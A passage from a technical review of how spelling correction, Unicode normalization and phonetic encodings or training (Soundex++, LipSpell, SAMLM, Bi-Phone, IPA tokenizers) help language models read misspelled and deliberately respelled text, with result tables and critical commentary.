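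Le and colleagues extended Soundex to encode disguised words when they built ANTHRO, their collection of misspellings from online comments. Their version, Soundex++, treats look-alike characters, which ordinary Soundex has no rule for, as the letters they stand for, so "0" counts as "o" and "@" as "a". It also has adjustable levels that set how many opening letters it keeps before turning the rest into digits. Level 0 keeps one, as Soundex does, level 1 keeps two, and so on. At level 1, "democrats" and "demokRATs" share the code DE5263, and "dirty" and "dirrrty" share DI630.

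A higher level prevents some collisions. For example, level 1 separates "yar" from "year" because their second letters differ. But no level can match "fone" with "phone", because every level keeps at least the first letter. Soundex++ therefore suits people who disguise a word but leave its beginning intact so that readers will recognize it, and is less suitable for people who spell by ear.

### Sound, spelling and context together

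A code narrows the search, but several words may share it. Le, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *CRYPTEXT*, describe a tool that combines the code with two further tests. Its database holds more than two million spellings from online text, grouped by sound. To restore a disguised word, it goes through three steps:

1. It finds the English words that have the same Soundex++ code as the typed word, by default at level 1.
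2. It rejects those that are too many edits away, by default more than three.
3. It ranks the rest with a masked language model such as BERT, which estimates how well each word fits the words on both sides.

In one example from *CRYPTEXT*, "republicans", "repubLIEcans" and "republic@@ns" have the same code. Ignoring capitals, "repubLIEcans" is one edit from the correct word and "republic@@ns" is two. A limit of one edit would therefore link only "repubLIEcans" to "republicans", while the default limit links both misspellings.

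The procedure resembles the noisy-channel formula, with the masked model in the role of P(*w*). But the code and the edit limit only accept or reject a word, whereas P(*x* | *w*) would give the probability of each error. A candidate one edit away therefore gets no advantage over one three edits away. A respelling that changes one of the first two letters, such as "fone", fails at the first step, and context cannot recover the right word. Le and colleagues give no figures for how often the tool restores the right word.

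### LipSpell

*LipSpell* (Araujo, November 2026) presents a corrector that needs no neural network. It measures how different two words sound instead of just comparing their codes.

LipSpell collects candidate words that are within about two edits of the misspelling or have a similar phonetic code. To produce the code, it converts the spelling into phonemes by rule (grapheme-to-phoneme conversion) and assigns each phoneme to one of seven broad classes, such as vowels, nasals and hissing sounds. It encodes the first sound like the others, so it avoids the Soundex problem with first letters. For example, "cemetery" and "semetary" both get the code SVNVTVLV.

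It then gives each candidate a score:

$$S(w\mid x)=\log P(w)-4\,d_{\text{orth}}-1.5\,d_{\text{kb}}-4\,d_{\text{phon}}$$

The first term rewards common words. The others subtract points for three kinds of distance from the misspelling:

- $d_{\text{orth}}$ is ordinary edit distance, with a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit.
- $d_{\text{kb}}$ is edit distance weighted by the keyboard, so that a wrong letter from a neighbouring key costs about 0.33 and one from a distant key costs 1.
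- $d_{\text{phon}}$ is edit distance between the two strings of phonemes. The cost of exchanging two sounds depends on how many of 24 features they share, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. Exchanging "p" and "b" costs 0.06, "p" and "t" 0.16, and "p" and a vowel like the one in "see" 0.53.

Araujo chose the weights by trying out combinations on 800 misspellings that were not in the test sets.

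The table shows how often each program's first suggestion was right, in percent. Aspell and Hunspell are widely used open-source spell checkers. Aspell combines edit distance with codes like Metaphone's, while Hunspell relies on spelling and on rules for word endings. The third program is a short demonstration from Norvig's *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (2007). According to Araujo, it picks the most common word within two edits of the misspelling.

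| Test set | Aspell | Hunspell | Norvig | LipSpell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvig's first set (270 errors) | 75.6 | 64.4 | 75.2 | 78.5 |
| Norvig's second set (400) | 77.3 | 65.5 | 71.5 | 74.8 |
| Aspell's own list (516) | 58.7 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 56.4 |
| Wikipedia (300) | 83.3 | 55.3 | 78.0 | 81.7 |
| British schoolchildren (300) | 26.7 | 17.3 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| Learners of English (1,000) | 72.8 | 66.9 | 77.1 | 77.3 |

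LipSpell beat Hunspell and Norvig's program on all six sets, though its lead over Norvig's on the largest set was two words in a thousand. It beat Aspell on three sets and lost to it on the other three. The loss on the Wikipedia set is hard to interpret, because Araujo reports that Aspell's dictionary contains only 70.3 percent of the correct words in that set, yet Aspell restored 83.3 percent of them. The two figures must count words differently, or one of them is wrong.

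About three quarters of LipSpell's advantage over Norvig's program comes from errors of two or more edits, although these are only 791 of the 2,786 errors across the six sets combined. LipSpell corrected 80.6 percent of the single-edit errors and Norvig's program 79.7 percent. On the larger errors, the figures were 39.1 and 32.7 percent. Sound helps where spelling is a poor guide, but LipSpell still gets most of those words wrong. Sound is not enough by itself. When Araujo ranked candidates only by sound and word frequency, the first suggestion was right for 13 to 41 percent of the errors in the five sets tested.

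The four English successes that Araujo lists show how LipSpell's phonetic term works. For "semetary", Norvig's program suggests "secretary" and LipSpell suggests "cemetery". For "proplen", Norvig's program suggests "people" and LipSpell suggests "problem". In all four cases, the right word and the wrong one are both two edits from the misspelling, so the phonetic term only had to break a tie in edit distance.

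LipSpell's weights put the intended word at a disadvantage when other candidates are fewer edits away. Araujo lists "nite" among the errors that LipSpell should handle. "Night" is three edits away and loses 12 points, while "nice" is one edit away and loses 4. With natural logarithms, "night" would have to be nearly 3,000 times as common as "nice" to make up the 8-point difference. "Night" sounds exactly like "nite", but judging by the penalties for similar consonants, that probably recovers less than one point. By this calculation, LipSpell would choose "nice", unless its dictionary contains "nite", in which case it would leave the word unchanged.

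LipSpell does better in some other languages. For the next table, Araujo retuned the weights for each language on half of the misspellings and tested on the other half.

| Language | Aspell | Hunspell | Norvig | LipSpell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 67.1 | 70.1 | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| Russian | 72.0 | 67.6 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| Hebrew | 39.3 | 33.6 | 62.3 | 74.6 |
| Turkish | 26.7 | 47.1 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
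| French | 62.3 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

These tests include only errors whose correct form is in LipSpell's dictionary, which Norvig's program also uses. Aspell and Hunspell had to use their own dictionaries, and Aspell's Turkish dictionary contains only 32 percent of the correct words. The comparison with Norvig's program is therefore the fairest. LipSpell loses only in French, to Hunspell, whose rules for word endings give it an advantage.

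Some of LipSpell's failures occur because it relies on sound and word frequency and ignores the rest of the sentence. The Portuguese misspelling "dijitara" sounds exactly like the intended word, "digitara" ("had typed"), but LipSpell changes it to the far more common "digitar" ("to type"). It also changes "beiges", a misspelling of "beges" ("beige"), to "beijos" ("kisses"). LipSpell returns any word in its dictionary unchanged, so it cannot detect "their" in place of "there".

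### Normalizing characters

Some changes to a text don't require guessing the intended word. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, often allows several ways to write what looks like the same text. The letter "é" can be a single character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two versions have different bytes, so a tokenizer may split them differently. Unicode normalization converts such variants to one form. NFC joins the letter and accent, NFD separates them, and neither loses information that matters to a reader.

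A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces special versions of characters with plain ones. It turns the full-width "ＡＩ" of Japanese fonts into "AI" and removes the circles from circled letters. This kind of conversion protected XGLM's tokenizer from decorative text in the tests described earlier. But NFKC can also remove formatting that carries meaning. For example, it turns 2⁵ into 25, which changes a mathematics problem.

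NFKC does not replace look-alikes from other alphabets. The Cyrillic "і" in "nіght" is a Ukrainian letter, not a variant of the Latin "i", so replacing it takes a separate table of look-alikes. Applying that table to all text would damage Ukrainian. Removing accents can damage text too. It undoes accents added to evade a filter, but it also changes the Spanish "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus").

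These steps work very well against the tricks they target. Le and colleagues tested them on attacks against classifiers of abusive text. VIPER, which adds accents, misled RoBERTa almost every time, but only about 10 percent of the time after a program removed the accents. Replacing look-alike characters with plain letters cut DeepWordBug's success rate against BERT from 58 to 4 percent. The same cleaning did nothing against the respellings in ANTHRO.

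LipSpell keeps accents but adds only 0.15 to its keyboard distance for a missing or wrong one. In a test on 500 Portuguese errors from Wikipedia, this raised the share of correct first suggestions from 73.2 to 76.2 percent. Errors involving only accents made up more than half of the full Portuguese collection, so a corrector that ignored accents altogether would be unable to tell many real words apart.

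### Correctors that learn from examples

Before large language models, researchers also trained neural networks to recognize misspelled words. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2019 system by Pruthi and colleagues that represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them. The design was inspired by people's ability to read scrambled words. It gives "dcotor" the same representation as "doctor", but "doctro" gets a different one because its last letter has changed.

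The network reads the whole sentence and predicts the correct words. It outputs an unknown token for any word outside its training vocabulary. In these cases, Pruthi and colleagues tried passing the original word through, replacing it with a word irrelevant to the task, and using a second, more general corrector.

A year later, Jones and colleagues introduced robust encodings, or RobEn, which group words that share possible typos and give each group a single token instead of recovering the exact word. A classifier then receives the same input for "bird", "brid" and "bidr". The simplest version joins any two words with a typo in common, so chains of these links create large groups of unrelated words. The final version uses smaller groups, which makes it slightly less robust to typos but preserves more of the meaning.

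Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, measured accuracy on 500 sentences from film reviews under an attack that could misspell up to ten words in each, with one edit per word. In a second version, the attack could also add or delete spaces. Their system, MockingBERT, replaces BERT's tokenizer with a small network that reads characters and imitates the vectors BERT takes as input. The table gives accuracy in percent.

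| System | Clean text | Letters attacked | Letters and spaces attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 91.4 | 42.2 | 38.8 |
| BERT with RobEn, simple groups | 69.4 | 64.6 | 27.4 |
| BERT with RobEn, final version | 75.8 | 72.6 | 33.8 |
| BERT with MockingBERT | 86.2 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

RobEn's final version gained 30 points under attack and lost 16 on clean text, so the gain would outweigh the loss only if more than about a third of all sentences were under attack. It also offered no protection once the attack could move spaces, because it relies on spaces to find the words. Ordinary correctors share this weakness. Most would treat "onspaciousness", an example from Ingels, as one badly misspelled word. Ingels built a system that looks for word boundaries and spelling errors at the same time.

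Determined writers can also get past learned correctors. In tests by Le and colleagues, NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector from 2020, helped less against the respellings in ANTHRO than against TextBugger's artificial typos. They point out that NeuSpell learned from common and artificial misspellings, while the spellings people invent are far more varied.

Large language models can now recover the intended word when given a simple instruction. Araujo notes that they do well on errors like "their" for "there", where the right word depends on the sentence, and suggests that they could rerank LipSpell's candidates. But the comparison in *LipSpell* doesn't include a large language model, so it can't show how much less accurate the simpler program is.

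Correction by a language model also doesn't strictly happen before tokenization, because the correcting model has its own tokenizer. It receives "do", "ct" and "ro" just as the main model would have. The extra step can still help if the model recovers words better when that is its only task. In the Chinese idiom test described earlier, models told to look for homophones recovered many more of them when they reasoned first. But a model asked to correct a text may also rephrase it, while a dictionary-based program can only replace words.

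### What correction costs

The best-known drawback of spelling correction is that it can change words that were already right. Names are affected most, since they are often missing from the dictionary and may closely resemble common words. Ingels shows that the problem has no general solution. "Wether" is a misspelling in "wether to be or not to be" but correct in "Is that our wether grazing over there?", where it means a castrated ram.

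Careful systems therefore change a word only if the correction is much more probable than the original. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, they require

$$\log P(w\mid x)-\log P(x\mid x)>\theta$$

where θ is a margin that the designer sets. They also refuse to touch numbers, punctuation and single letters. A larger margin protects more names but leaves more errors in place.

Whether a spelling corrector helps depends on how many errors the text contains. Jurafsky and Martin put the share of misspelled words at 1 to 2 percent in carefully retyped text and 10 to 15 percent in web searches. Suppose a corrector repairs 80 percent of errors and wrongly changes 1 percent of correct words. In 1,000 words of retyped text with 15 errors, it would remove 12 errors and add about 10. In 1,000 words of searches with 125 errors, it would remove 100 and add about 9. Current language models already read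 most typos correctly, so for them, correcting the retyped text would do more harm than good.

Dialect and informal writing have no agreed correct form for a corrector to produce. Sperduti and Moreo mention literary translation, where a character's dialect is part of the text and the translator may want to find an equivalent. Romanized Hindi is a more common case. A corrector with an English dictionary could change "yar" to "year", and even one with a Hindi dictionary would have to decide which of "haan", "haa" and "ha" to treat as correct.

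Correcting a spelling can also remove useful information. Sperduti and Moreo point out that someone who types "allñow" for "allow" probably has a Spanish keyboard, which helps a program that tries to identify an author's background. Deliberate respellings often express an opinion. In a sample of tweets from November 2021, Le and colleagues found that 67 percent of the results of a search for "democrats" were negative, compared with 87 percent when the search also covered respellings such as "democRATs". For "vaccine", including respellings raised the share from 46 to 61 percent. A corrector that changes "democRATs" to "democrats" removes an insult that a classifier of opinions or abuse needs. Le and colleagues suggest using the presence of a respelling as an extra signal, which requires keeping the original text alongside the correction.

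Keeping both spellings would also preserve ambiguity. Jezabek and Singh call correction "destructive" because a misspelling may fit several words, and the corrector passes on only one. If it changes "acress" to "across", the language model loses the original spelling, which it could have used with the rest of the paragraph to infer "actress".

Finally, correction takes time and memory. LipSpell scores 200 to 400 candidates for each misspelling on average, and its index takes up about half a gigabyte for English and more than eight for Turkish, where words have many more forms. CRYPTEXT has to run a masked language model in addition to its search. A large language model that corrects a text has to regenerate all of it, one token at a time, before the main model can begin to answer.

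## Can a model be trained to read words by their sound?

A spelling corrector changes "moovee" to "movie" before the language model reads it. Another approach leaves the spelling alone and teaches the model that the two spellings sound the same. Researchers have tried adding a sound code for each word to the input, training models to predict pronunciation, and replacing ordinary letters with phonetic symbols. All of these methods need a program that derives sound from spelling, which is least reliable on misspelled words.

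### Adding sound codes to the text

Sound should be especially useful for romanized Hindi, which has no fixed spelling. In *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words*, Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal gave BERT and RoBERTa each word along with its Soundex code. For example, a Hindi word for "okay" can be spelled "acha", "achha" or "acchha", and all three spellings have the code A200.

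They arranged the words $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and their codes $s_1,\dots,s_n$ in two ways. One method, SMLM, appends the codes to the end of the sentence:

$$t_1,\,t_2,\,\dots,\,t_n,\;|\;,\,s_1,\,s_2,\,\dots,\,s_n$$

The bar stands for a marker that separates the two parts. The other method, SAMLM, interleaves them, so that each code comes directly after its word:

$$t_1,\,s_1,\,t_2,\,s_2,\,\dots,\,t_n,\,s_n$$

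Take "owsome looook bhaijan" ("awesome look, brother"), one of their test sentences after an attack program had stretched "look".

| Method | Input |
|---|---|
| SMLM | owsome, looook, bhaijan, separator, O250, L200, B250 |
| SAMLM | owsome, O250, looook, L200, bhaijan, B250 |

"Look" also has the code L200, so that part of the input is the same for both spellings.

BERT and RoBERTa originally learned by predicting hidden tokens. Mamta and colleagues continued this training on 33,014 Hindi-English sentences with their codes, hiding 15 percent of the tokens at random. The loss is

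$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid \text{rest of the input})$$

where *N* is the number of hidden tokens and $x_i$ is the correct token at the *i*-th hidden place. The loss is low when the model gives the correct tokens a high probability. To predict a hidden word, the model can use both the surrounding words and the word's code. To predict a hidden code, it can use the word. Training therefore rewards it for learning which spellings go with which codes. The surrounding words also help it to distinguish words that share a code, such as "yar" and "year".

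Interleaving should make these links easier to learn because it always puts each code next to its word. BERT's tokenizer splits the codes and many words into several tokens, so in the appended format the distance between a word and its code varies, and the model has to work out which code belongs to which word.

The researchers tested the models on classifying the sentiment of Facebook posts and recognizing offensive tweets. Their attack, modelled on the one by Das and colleagues, replaces groups of letters with similar-sounding ones, starting with the most important words, until the model changes its answer. They ran it separately against each model, and it altered about half the words in a text. The table gives the BERT models' accuracy in percent.

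| Model | Sentiment, before attack | Sentiment, after | Offensive tweets, before | Offensive tweets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 | 37.9 | 84.1 | 49.1 |
| Extra training on Hindi-English text | 68.6 | 41.2 | 88.3 | 53.5 |
| Extra training with phonemes appended | 68.7 | 43.8 | 87.0 | 53.1 |
| SMLM (codes appended) | 69.3 | 54.0 | 88.3 | 68.8 |
| SAMLM (codes interleaved) | 70.4 | 62.5 | 88.9 | 66.3 |

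On sentiment, the attack cut accuracy by a relative 44 percent for plain BERT, 36 percent for the model with phonemes and 11 percent for the one with interleaved codes. (The paper lists 24.87 percent for the phoneme model, but that is the drop in percentage points.) Before the attack, the codes made little difference, with SAMLM scoring less than two points above the model that had the same extra training without codes.

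The advantage was also smaller when the attack did not adapt to each model. In a second test, Mamta and colleagues created the misspellings by attacking plain BERT, then tested the other models on the same texts. The model given only extra training on Hindi-English text scored 57.5 percent on sentiment and 70.2 percent on offensive tweets, while SAMLM scored 63.0 and 75.3. People who respell words in ordinary messages are not targeting a particular model's weak points, so five points may be a better estimate of the everyday benefit than twenty.

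The evidence for interleaving is mixed. Interleaving did better than appending on sentiment with BERT, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT, and on Punjabi-English text. Appending did better on offensive tweets, by 2.5 points with BERT and 7.4 with RoBERTa, and on unaltered Bengali-English comments, where it scored 75.9 percent and interleaving scored 71.0. Some words in those comments are in Bengali script, for which Soundex has no codes, and the researchers suggest that the gaps disrupt the interleaved pattern.

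Soundex describes sound much less precisely than phonemes do, but it protected the models better, probably because it ignores vowels after the first letter. The respellings that the paper shows, such as "moovee", "looook" and "mee" for "mai" ("I"), change only vowels, so their Soundex codes stay the same. A phoneme sequence changes whenever the conversion program assigns different sounds to the new vowels.

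This also means that the attack suited the defence. Someone who knew about the codes could get around them by changing a word's first letter or using a digit. The models already failed on "W8 is ovr", because Soundex ignores the 8 and gives "W8" the code W000, while "wait" has W300. The codes also cannot replace the words, since SAMLM's accuracy on unaltered text was about seven points lower on both tasks when it received only the codes.

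### Phonemes for speech-recognition errors

The phoneme model in that comparison follows a design from *PhonemeBERT* (Sundararaman, Kumar and Vepa, 2021), which deals with speech recognition errors. These errors resemble homophone errors because a speech recognizer often writes a real word that sounds like the one the speaker said.

PhonemeBERT starts from RoBERTa and reads the transcript followed by a sequence of phonemes. Its training loss is the sum of the losses for predicting hidden words from the other words, hidden phonemes from the other phonemes, and hidden words or phonemes from both sequences. A separate model produces the phonemes directly from the audio, so they can be right where the transcript is wrong.

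Sundararaman and colleagues converted written text to synthetic speech, added background noise and ran a speech recognizer on the result. The recognizer got about 31 percent of the words in the training text wrong. On one task, sorting questions into 50 types, a RoBERTa model with extra training on faulty transcripts sorted 77.8 percent of the questions correctly, and PhonemeBERT sorted 81.4 percent correctly.

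A misspelled message comes with no audio, so a third variant is more relevant here. It computed the phonemes from the faulty transcript itself and still reached 80.8 percent. These phonemes add no information to the transcript, but they may make similarities between words easier for the model to use. The benefit was uneven on sentiment, where accuracy rose from 44.5 to 46.2 percent but the F1 score averaged over the five classes fell from 40.8 to 39.0.

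A later retest, *Contrastive Learning for Improving ASR Robustness in Spoken Language Understanding* (2022), also computed phonemes from the transcript. Accuracy rose from 84.1 to 86.0 percent at classifying questions from a shorter list of types. It barely changed on two sets of spoken requests, from 94.5 to 94.8 percent on one and from 84.0 to 83.8 percent on the other.

Training with phonemes can help even if the model receives only words afterwards. When Sundararaman and colleagues gave the trained PhonemeBERT only the words, it sorted 79.6 percent of the questions correctly, retaining half of the full improvement. This suggests that a model could be trained with phonemes and then deployed on ordinary text.

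### Predicting pronunciation as a training task

Gupta, Sai and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bi-Phone* for misspellings by people who write English as a second language. Such writers may confuse two English sounds that their first language does not distinguish, and then spell a word with the wrong one. The researchers extracted a list of these confusions for each language from transliteration models, which rewrite words in another script according to their sound.

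They took a large list of English words, transliterated each one into another script, and then transliterated the result back into English. Through Bengali, "evasion" becomes এভাসন and returns as "ebason". An alignment program then matches the phonemes of the two words, here in a notation that writes English sounds with ordinary letters:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
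| evasion | IH | V | EY | ZH | AH | N |
| ebason | IH | B | EY | ZH | AH | N |

The only difference is that V has become B. "Where" comes back from Hindi as "vare" (W becomes V), and "grabs" comes back from Tamil as "craps" (G becomes K, and B becomes P). Gupta and colleagues counted such changes over the whole list to estimate how likely speakers of each language are to confuse each pair of sounds, and kept the ten most frequent confusions per language.

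Their program, Bi-Phone, uses these estimates to generate misspellings. If *h* is the phoneme sequence of the word *w*, the probability of the misspelling $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)=\sum_{\tilde h}P(\tilde h\mid h)\,P(\tilde w\mid\tilde h)$$

The first factor is the probability that the writer changes the sounds *h* into $\tilde h$, and the second is the probability that the writer spells $\tilde h$ as $\tilde w$. Bi-Phone treats each sound independently of its neighbours. It can also respell a word without changing any sound, as in "lafter" for "laughter".

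Native speakers rated as plausible 58 percent of the Bengali misspellings that changed V to B, 54 percent of the Hindi ones that changed the "th" of "they" to the "th" of "thin", and at most 47 percent for any of the Tamil changes. To see whether such misspellings occur in practice, the researchers searched nearly 32 million web sentences that contained at least one word missing from an English dictionary. They found Bi-Phone's Hindi misspellings in about 362,000 of them, and human checks suggested that about 70 percent of these matches were genuine.

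They then built a test called FunGLUE from SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. They misspelled about 30 percent of the words in only one part of each item, such as the question. For example, "Is it possible for someone to die of laughter" became "is it pasebal for someone to die of lafter". They used only Hindi and Bengali confusions and checked every misspelling by hand.

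Gupta and colleagues tested two models with similar designs, mT5, which reads subwords, and ByT5, which reads bytes. Both learned the tasks from clean text. The researchers also trained a version of each model for 100,000 additional steps. The model spent 80 percent of this training filling in missing stretches of text, as usual, and the other 20 percent converting words to phonemes, such as "building" to B, IH, L, D, IH, NG. A conversion program supplied the phonemes for about two million of the most frequent words on the web.

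The table gives accuracy in percent, or F1 scores for MultiRC and ReCoRD. "Phonetic" means the version with phoneme training, tested on the misspelled text.

| Task | mT5, clean | mT5, misspelled | Phonetic mT5 | ByT5, clean | ByT5, misspelled | Phonetic ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 78.1 | 68.8 | 71.8 | 79.2 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| CB (inference) | 92.9 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 91.1 | 80.4 | 87.5 |
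| COPA (causes and effects) | 61.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 73.0 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 70.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| ReCoRD (reading) | 68.3 | 59.5 | 56.9 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 70.9 |
| RTE (inference) | 74.4 | 67.9 | 61.4 | 81.2 | 70.4 | 76.2 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 68.0 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| Average | 73.7 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 73.8 |

Misspellings lowered mT5's score by about seven points on average and ByT5's by about five. Phoneme training recovered four fifths of ByT5's drop, but mT5 ended up a point lower than before the training.

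Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to subword tokenization. Misspelled words contain tokens that are rare in clean text, so mT5 never learned good vectors for them. Tokenization also limits phoneme training. If "laughter" is a single token, learning its pronunciation changes that token's vector but not the vectors of the pieces in "lafter". In ByT5, the two words share most of their bytes, so what the model learns from one can carry over to the other.

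The study does not prove that learning about sound caused ByT5's improvement. Gupta and colleagues did not compare the phonetic version with a ByT5 given 100,000 extra steps of ordinary training, and they do not report how the phonetic version scores on clean text. On COPA and MultiRC, it did better on misspelled text than the original did on clean text, so it may simply have become a better model. Some of the tests are also small. CB has only 56 items, so the seven-point gain there is four answers. The two million most frequent words on the web also probably include many common misspellings, although Gupta and colleagues emphasize that the model never trained on misspelled examples.

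Spelling correction was less effective. The researchers ran the corrector NeuSpell on the test and even marked the misspelled words for it. On average, this raised mT5's score by about one point and lowered ByT5's by two. NeuSpell's replacement was often further from the intended word than the misspelling was.

### Replacing letters with phonetic symbols

A more radical design removes ordinary spelling from the input. In *Phonemes to the Rescue*, Miletić, Kallini and Shutova (2026) converted text into the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which has symbols for the sounds of all languages, and trained subword tokenizers on the result. For example, "tokenization" becomes "towkənəzejʃən" before the tokenizer splits it.

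The aim was to treat languages more equally rather than to handle misspellings. A tokenizer trained on ordinary text splits languages like Burmese and Amharic into many more tokens than English, because their scripts are rare or absent in its training data. In the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), all languages share about 200 symbols, so the tokenizer can reuse pieces it learned from other languages.

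The researchers trained 32 pairs of tokenizers on 18 languages and evaluated them on 24. Both tokenizers in a pair had the same settings, but one learned from ordinary text and the other from text in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA). The researchers then trained four GPT-2 models with about 240 million parameters each, two on ordinary text and two on IPA. They tested the models on XNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and PAWS-X, a benchmark for recognizing paraphrases. On average, the IPA models were about as accurate as the text models and needed fewer tokens. The IPA models did better in Greek, which neither tokenizer had trained on, and slightly worse in Thai and Chinese.

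An appendix tests how the best tokenizer of each kind reacts when a program deletes characters at random. These are the average numbers of tokens per word:

| Characters deleted | Text tokenizer | IPA tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.89 | 2.84 |
| 10% | 6.02 | 2.85 |
| 15% | 6.15 | 2.83 |

The IPA tokenizer's number of tokens per word hardly changes, but this doesn't show that it is robust. Deletions also make words shorter, so if the number of tokens per word stays constant, each token covers less. Between the lowest and highest rates of deletion, the average length of a token fell by 12 percent for IPA and by 8 percent for text. By that measure, the errors disturbed the IPA tokenizer more.

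The test covers only the tokenizers, and Miletić and colleagues do not report how accurate the language models are on damaged text. They also do not state whether the program deleted letters before converting the text to IPA or deleted phonetic symbols afterward. The order matters because a real typing error happens before the conversion, and one missing letter can change several of the sounds that follow. So it is still unknown whether a model that reads IPA handles misspellings better.

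A model trained only on IPA also outputs IPA. Converting this back to ordinary spelling would require another program, and Miletić and colleagues know of no public tool that does this for many languages. Their design therefore suits tasks like classification better than generating text.

### Homophones

Words that sound the same are written the same way in IPA, so a model that reads IPA would receive the same input for "week" and "weak". Swapping the two words, which caused errors in some of the TokSuite models, could not affect it. But the model would also lose the difference between the words when the writer had spelled them correctly.

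This destroys more information in some languages than in others. Miletić and colleagues measured how often different written words have the same IPA form. The rate was 43 percent in French, which has many silent endings, 28 percent in Chinese and 11 percent in English. In Serbian, whose spelling follows pronunciation closely, it was below 0.1 percent. They consider such collisions negligible in most languages and expect a model to resolve the rest from context. Their results on XNLI and PAWS-X are consistent with this, but both tests use full sentences, which provide much more context than a search query or a name.

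Adding sound to the text, as SMLM and SAMLM do, avoids this loss because the model still receives the spelling. It also protects the model less, since the wrong word can still mislead it.

### Working out the sound of a misspelled word

Designs that feed phonemes to the model rely on grapheme-to-phoneme conversion. If the converter assigns the wrong phonemes to a misspelled word, the model receives both the misspelling and the wrong phonemes, or only the wrong phonemes if IPA has replaced the text.

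A small spelling error can greatly change the predicted sound. *r-G2P* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "occured", a common misspelling of "occurred". The missing "r" hardly matters to a human reader, but the paper's converter, a small neural network, pronounced the end of the word like "cured". The converter mispronounced 22 percent of the words in a clean pronunciation dictionary and 42 to 45 percent of those in three collections of real text with errors. Training on artificial misspellings and adding the neighbouring words as context reduced the error rates on real text to 33 to 35 percent. Running a commercial spell checker before conversion helped almost as much.

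Informal spellings are harder still. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents over 18,000 sentences in English, Vietnamese and Korean, mostly from social media, with the correct pronunciation of words like "luv", "soooo" and "idk". It measures the phoneme error rate, which is the edit distance between the predicted and correct phonemes divided by the number of phonemes in the correct pronunciation. The table gives this rate for English, in percent.

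| Converter | Standard words | Informal spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Epitran (fixed rules) | 13.4 | 45.1 |
| ByT5, trained on a pronunciation dictionary | 10.5 | 46.6 |
| ByT5, also trained on informal text | 5.2 | 29.8 |
| The same, after a program that standardizes spelling | 14.2 | 18.0 |
| ByT5 that writes the standard word first | 4.7 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B that writes the standard word first | 10.2 | 14.3 |

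For most of their languages, Miletić and colleagues used the converter Epitran, whose error rate in Vietnamese rose from 34.7 percent on standard words to 75.1 percent on informal ones. These averages overstate the problem for respellings that keep the sound, because more than a quarter of the English test items are shortenings such as "pls" and "idk", whose letters do not give the full pronunciation. But Jeon and colleagues report that conventional converters also tend to read "luv", which keeps the sound, letter by letter.

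The converters in the last two rows of the table improved the results by looking up the informal spelling in a list when they could and writing out the standard word before producing its phonemes. This makes the approach partly circular, because the sound was supposed to help the model recognize the word. If a converter has already changed "idk" to "I don't know", it could pass those words directly to the language model, and the phonemes would add little.

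The argument is weaker for spellings like "nite", where ordinary pronunciation rules give the right sound without anyone having to recognize "night". It also does not apply to Soundex, which does not work out a word's actual pronunciation. Soundex gives both "occured" and "occurred" the code O263. But it gives "nite" and "night" different codes, so it would not help with the example that a phoneme converter could handle best.

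Converters make many errors in some languages even when the spelling is correct. Miletić and colleagues compared Epitran's output with pronunciations from Wiktionary, using a measure that counts an error as smaller when the sounds are similar. The error rate was 0.4 percent for Spanish and 6 percent for English, but 22 percent for Thai, 25 percent for Arabic and 26 percent for Chinese. They suggest that poor conversion may explain why their IPA models did worse in Thai and Chinese.

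### Larger models

Nearly all these experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and there is little sign that anyone has trained larger models on sound to make them robust to misspellings. Liao and Shi came closest by training a version of Llama 3.1 8B on pronunciations, but they did not test it on misspellings. The model learned to begin some answers by transcribing up to two words from the question into IPA, so it could in principle write down how "nite" sounds before interpreting it.

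Other recent work trains larger models on sound for different purposes. *OLaPh* (2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters that learned to convert English, French, German and Spanish sentences into phonemes, not to understand them. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words* (2025) trains a language model to correct speech-recognition transcripts. It also gives the model a phonetic version of each transcript, because such correctors tend to choose words that make sense over words that match what the speaker said. A model that corrects misspellings could make the same mistake with an unusual name, so the method may be worth testing on typed text.

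Larger models may also gain less from a separate source of information about sound, because they already recognize many informal spellings. Jeon and colleagues asked five commercial models to transcribe the same informal words. With 27 examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest English error rate of the five, 17.4 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for Epitran. The much smaller Qwen2.5 model they had trained for the task had an error rate of 14.3 percent. In Korean, the best commercial model had an error rate of 42.6 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for their trained ByT5.

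## Does training on noisy text or varied token splits help?

A language model can learn to cope with misspellings by training on noisy text or varied token splits. Noisy text contains misspelled words, so the model might read "doctro" during training and have to respond as if the text contained "doctor". This gives it practice with particular errors. With varied splits, the spelling stays the same but the tokens change, so "doctor" sometimes reaches the model as "do", "ct" and "or" instead of as a single token. The model then learns to work with small pieces of words, which could help with any error that leaves some of those pieces intact. Neither method slows down the finished model, whereas a spelling corrector has to run on every text.

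### Training on noisy text

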